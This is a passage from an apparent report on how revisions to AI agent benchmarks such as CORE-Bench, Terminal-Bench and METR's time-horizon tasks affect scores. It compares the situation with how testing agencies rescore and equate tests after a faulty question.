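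| Tasks removed | 1 | 15 more |
| Tasks added | None | 10 |
| Agent's answers | Same run | New run |

The rise is easy to explain because the agent's answers stayed the same, but the fall is harder to explain because everything changed at once. The fall is also small, since the agent succeeded on 35 of 39 tasks and would have succeeded on about 37 at the old rate.

Several things could explain a difference of two tasks. The agent may have lost easy points when the shortcuts were removed, the new tasks may be harder, or it may have been unlucky. Time limits probably contributed too. In its runs with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Claude Code failed seven tasks on v1.1 and ran out of time on five of them. In one case, Opus 4.5 had worked out the right answer but had not finished when its 45 minutes were up.

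CORE-Agent's score with Opus 4.5 changed much more, rising from 42.2% on the original benchmark to 82.1% on v1.1, and Claude Code's lead shrank from 36 points to 8. Label and scoring corrections are unlikely to explain the whole increase, especially since removing shortcuts should lower an agent's score. Some part of the agent's software or settings probably changed too.

A software update alone can change a score by this much. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in two versions of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Accuracy on v1.1 of the benchmark was about 40% higher with version 0.122 than with the newer version 0.130.0. The older version scored 87.2%, so the newer one scored about 62% if the 40% is a proportion, or about 47% if it means percentage points. Either way, the update lowered the score by more points than the December regrading had added for Opus 4.5. The newer version ran about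 two-thirds as many commands and produced a quarter of the output. Anyone who publishes a score therefore needs to state the versions of both the agent and the benchmark.

### Running the same agents on both versions

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that maintainers run a common set of "anchor" agents on the old and new versions of a benchmark, with paired tasks where possible. The difference in the anchors' scores then measures the effect of the revision, provided that the agents themselves don't change. This result applies only to the kind of comparison that the anchors represent, so running complete agents as anchors doesn't show how the underlying models compare.

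Terminal-Bench, the set of 89 command-line tasks, has the best documented example. The Terminal-Bench (2026) team released version 2.1 in May with repairs to 28 tasks, and Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. They fitted a straight line to the results, in percentage points:

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

The line relating old scores to new ones predicts that an agent with 60% on the old version will get about 64.5% on the new one. The order of the agents stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order). But the line predicts some agents' scores poorly. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, over seven more than predicted, and climbed three places.

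Buchanan and colleagues also published the average pass rate for each repaired task. It rose on 17 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. The largest rise was from 5% to 80%, on a task whose tests had rejected valid solutions. The largest fall was from 53.3% to 36.7%, on a task whose old environment had not built properly, so the tests had no correct answer to compare with and passed wrong outputs. The average over all 28 tasks rose from 34.6% to 48.1%. Spread over the benchmark's 89 tasks, that adds 4.2 points to an average agent's score, which agrees well with the fitted line.

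Time limits can change a comparison even when the tasks stay the same. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic agent. When the limit was 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. A new benchmark version that changes the time limits should therefore list that change.

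### METR's revised time horizons

METR, a research group that tests AI models, went through a larger revision in January 2026. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. As METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains, the group added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. These are some of the results:

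| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

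METR had also switched to new testing software, so it checked the effect of that change separately. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes under the new software, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both, the estimates were nearly the same. It concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the revision. Running the same comparison on CORE-Bench could have shown why CORE-Agent's score doubled.

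Anchoring works less well when old models are no longer available. METR left out 19 of the 33 models it had measured before because they were no longer available, needed different software or were never near the frontier. To draw one trend back to 2019, it combined old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. The combined trend has almost exactly the same doubling time as the old one, 196 days. The earliest points are identical in both trends, so this agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

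Readers can easily mistake a change caused by a new benchmark version for a change in the models. In *METR time horizons now 10x year*, one reader said the most relevant news from the update was that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster", and contrasted this with the old doubling time of seven months. But seven months is the figure for the whole period since 2019. For models released since 2024, the old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days, or a tenfold increase per year, and the new tasks shortened it to 89 days.

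Scores can also change when the tasks and the models' answers stay the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the group's curve fitting lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

### Comparing agents on unchanged tasks

If an old agent can no longer run, it is still possible to compare its stored results with a newer agent's on the tasks that the revision left alone. The number of such tasks varies a lot:

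| Revision | Tasks before | Unchanged | Tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard to v1.1 | 45 | 14 | 39 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1 | 89 | 61 | 89 |
| METR's time horizon tasks | 170 | 102 | 228 |
| REPRO-Bench to REPRO-Bench-S | 112 | 99 | 112 |

Fourteen tasks are too few for comparing CORE-Bench scores across versions, since each would be worth 7 percentage points. The number of usable tasks is somewhat higher, because only the scoring changed for some of the 15 edited tasks, and anyone with the stored answers can rescore those. Having too few tasks is much less of a problem for REPRO-Bench-S.

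The 61 unchanged tasks are probably easier on average than the full benchmark, because most of the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired were hard. Two agents' scores on those 61 can be compared with each other, but not with a score on all 89. Small differences on so few tasks are also weak evidence that one agent is better. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concludes that close ranks on public leaderboards often don't support naming a winner once the shared tasks and the uncertainty are specified.

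### Version numbers and stored answers

Readers can make these comparisons only if they know which version each score belongs to. The research group Epoch AI, which runs its own tests of AI models, handles this well. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page has a log that gives each change a date, a version number and an expected effect on scores. For version 2.0.0, in February 2026, the group made a major upgrade to its agent software, environments and token limits. It retested key models and found that their scores rose significantly, and its default graph now shows only results from 2.0.0 onwards. It marked three later updates as not expected to affect existing scores. Given the Codex CLI example, it would be worth rerunning one old agent to test those predictions.

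The evaluation company Artificial Analysis has sometimes changed its index without such labels. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the index has had three named versions since 2024, and the company has also recalculated it on a new basis at least five times without changing its name. After such a change, the same models typically scored between 0.56 and 0.88 times their old scores. A model with 50 points could drop to between 28 and 44 even though the model itself hadn't changed.

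A version number is more reliable if it is tied to the exact files. Buchanan and colleagues recommend recording a digest for each task, a short code calculated from the task's contents. If someone alters one character in a README file, the digest changes, so an auditor can list the modified tasks automatically. For REPRO-Bench, the reproduction package, the item list and the label should each have their own digest, so users can tell whether to rescore an agent or rerun it.

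Publishing each agent's answer to each instance is the most useful step, because readers can then calculate the other comparisons themselves. They could apply the new labels to old answers, restrict a comparison to unchanged tasks, or leave out a correction they disagree with.

With enough data, a statistical model can link versions that few agents have in common. The economists' usual problem of comparing prices over time has a similar solution, but here the tool comes from testing. An *item-response model* estimates the abilities of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the simplest kind, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

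1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses such a model to put 733 versions of AI models on one scale, based on 40 sets of benchmark results. AI models tested in several periods link the sets. GPT-4o from May 2024, for example, has results in 17 of the 40, from 2024 to 2026. The method assumes that an AI model's ability stays fixed, which is reasonable for a model whose files don't change but not for an agent whose software updates every few weeks. REPRO-Bench has published results for only a handful of agents, far too few for this method.

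### What testing agencies do about a faulty question

Testing agencies have dealt with the same problem for decades. In May 1982, 300,000 students took a version of the SAT, the American college admissions test, that asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls around a larger one. Three students proved that the right answer, 4, was not among the choices. *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (Education Week, 1982) reported that the College Board recalculated the mathematics scores without the question, expecting most to stay the same and some to change by up to 10 points on the 200-to-800 scale. *Was There One Distractor Too Many?* (Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers, 1983) found that the question could also be considered ambiguous because it did not specify a frame of reference, so the error was not purely a wrong label.

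Dorans (1983), in *Effects on Score Distribution of Deleting an Unkeyable Item From a Test*, analysed two ways of neutralising an unkeyable question: counting every response as correct, or not scoring the question. A student with *R* right answers on the other *n* − 1 questions gets *R* + 1 out of *n* under the first method and *R* out of *n* − 1 under the second. Both methods put students in the same order, because both scores depend only on *R*. But the first method gives higher percentages, and the difference is largest for weak students.

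The same choice arises for a CORE-Bench task with a dead download link. An agent that solves 20 of the other 44 tasks scores 45.5% if the maintainers delete the task and 46.7% if they give every agent the point. Deletion is better for a benchmark, since no agent should get a point for a task that can't be done. Most importantly, the maintainers should apply the same rule to every agent and report which rule they used.

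The agency converts the number of right answers to a scaled score before reporting it to schools and colleges. It adjusts the conversion for each edition of the test so that a score of 600 means the same thing in May as in October. This adjustment is called *equating*. Dorans, Moses and Eignor consider it essential for any testing program that keeps producing new editions (*Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, 2010). The agency must decide whether to equate the test again after deleting a question. Dorans found that the effect on a student's score depends on the question, the rest of the test, the student's own response and the rounding rules.

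*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists the ways to collect data for comparing scores across editions of a test. In one design, the same people take both editions, which corresponds to running anchor agents on two versions of a benchmark. In another, different groups take different editions that share a set of questions, which correspond to the unchanged tasks in a benchmark.

Agents can take both versions without remembering the first, which is an advantage over students, who may improve with practice. But a testing agency has data from hundreds of thousands of students, while Buchanan and colleagues had 19 agents. An agency can also keep its shared questions secret, whereas a benchmark's public tasks may end up in the training data of later models and become easier for them.

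Equating gives everyone with the same old score the same new score, which makes sense if one edition was simply harder than another. But a repair should treat agents with the same old score differently. An agent should gain points if the program had rejected its valid answers and lose them if it relied on shortcuts. If Terminal-Bench's maintainers had used the fitted line to convert old scores, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 would have received seven points fewer than it deserved. A conversion formula is therefore best used to describe how a typical agent's score changed, not to replace rescoring or rerunning an agent.

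Testing agencies also have obligations to students that benchmark maintainers don't have to agents. *PSAT scores raised to fix error* (Li, 2003) reports that the College Board rescored the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, without a flawed writing question and changed only the scores that improved. That is fair to teenagers who may have made plans based on their results, but doing the same for agents would inflate their scores in the same way as a disagreement-only audit.

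### Repairing, freezing or retiring a benchmark

Gabor argues in *Every Benchmark is Broken* for frequent small corrections, as in open-source software, and suggests rerunning models only on the tasks that changed. In a comment on the article, someone who maintains benchmarks for a living objected that old models are often no longer available and that complex agents are slow and difficult to rerun. The commenter added that a benchmark is useful largely because its tasks stay fixed, and frequent changes remove that benefit.

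Rerunning only the changed tasks, as Gabor suggested, would have saved a lot of work for Terminal-Bench, where 28 of 89 tasks changed. But this is safe only if the agent has stayed the same. Otherwise, the score can combine the old agent's results on 61 tasks with the new agent's results on 28.

Freezing a benchmark doesn't always keep it fixed either, because tasks can depend on outside software and websites that change, as 12 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 did. If such tasks are left alone, agents tested in different months face different problems under the same version number. A benchmark can stay fixed only if it includes copies of all the outside software and web content its tasks need.

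The more practical approach is to freeze each version and keep it available, so people can use the old version for old comparisons and the corrected one for new ones. Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page lists versions 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 as active. This approach works less well if different groups publish competing repairs. The company Z.ai had already released its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Where an instruction did not match its test, Z.ai changed the instruction to describe what the test checks, while version 2.1 more often changes the test to accept any correct solution. Z.ai's revised instructions give the agent part of the answer, so scores on the two versions are not interchangeable even for the same task.

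Retiring a benchmark makes the most sense when so many tasks are faulty that the repaired version would be mostly new, or when models have seen the answers in training, which correcting labels doesn't fix. OpenAI chose to retire SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Benchmarks also go out of use once the best agents solve nearly every task. The evaluation company Vals AI archived Terminal-Bench 2.1 within months of its release.

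Nadgir and colleagues argue against retiring a benchmark just because accuracy has reached its ceiling. On CORE-Bench v1.1, one agent scored 100% and several scored 97.4%, so accuracy no longer separates the leaders. But GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run than GPT-5.4 at its high setting, with the same accuracy. The team also found that agents differed in how consistently they solved the same tasks. Such comparisons still need correct labels, because a cheap agent is useful only if its answers are right. However, repairing the benchmark took about six months and did little to distinguish the strongest agents by accuracy, so a team with limited time might reasonably have spent it on harder tasks.

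REPRO-Bench is a better candidate for repair than CORE-Bench was. Most of its instances needed no correction, and a replacement would need new reproduction reports of the same quality. The published scores also leave room for improvement, though current agents may score higher. The benchmark's maintainers should keep the original version and REPRO-Bench-S available under separate names. They could then collect further corrections and release them together, perhaps once a year, with a version number, a list of changes and new scores for at least two agents that can still be run.
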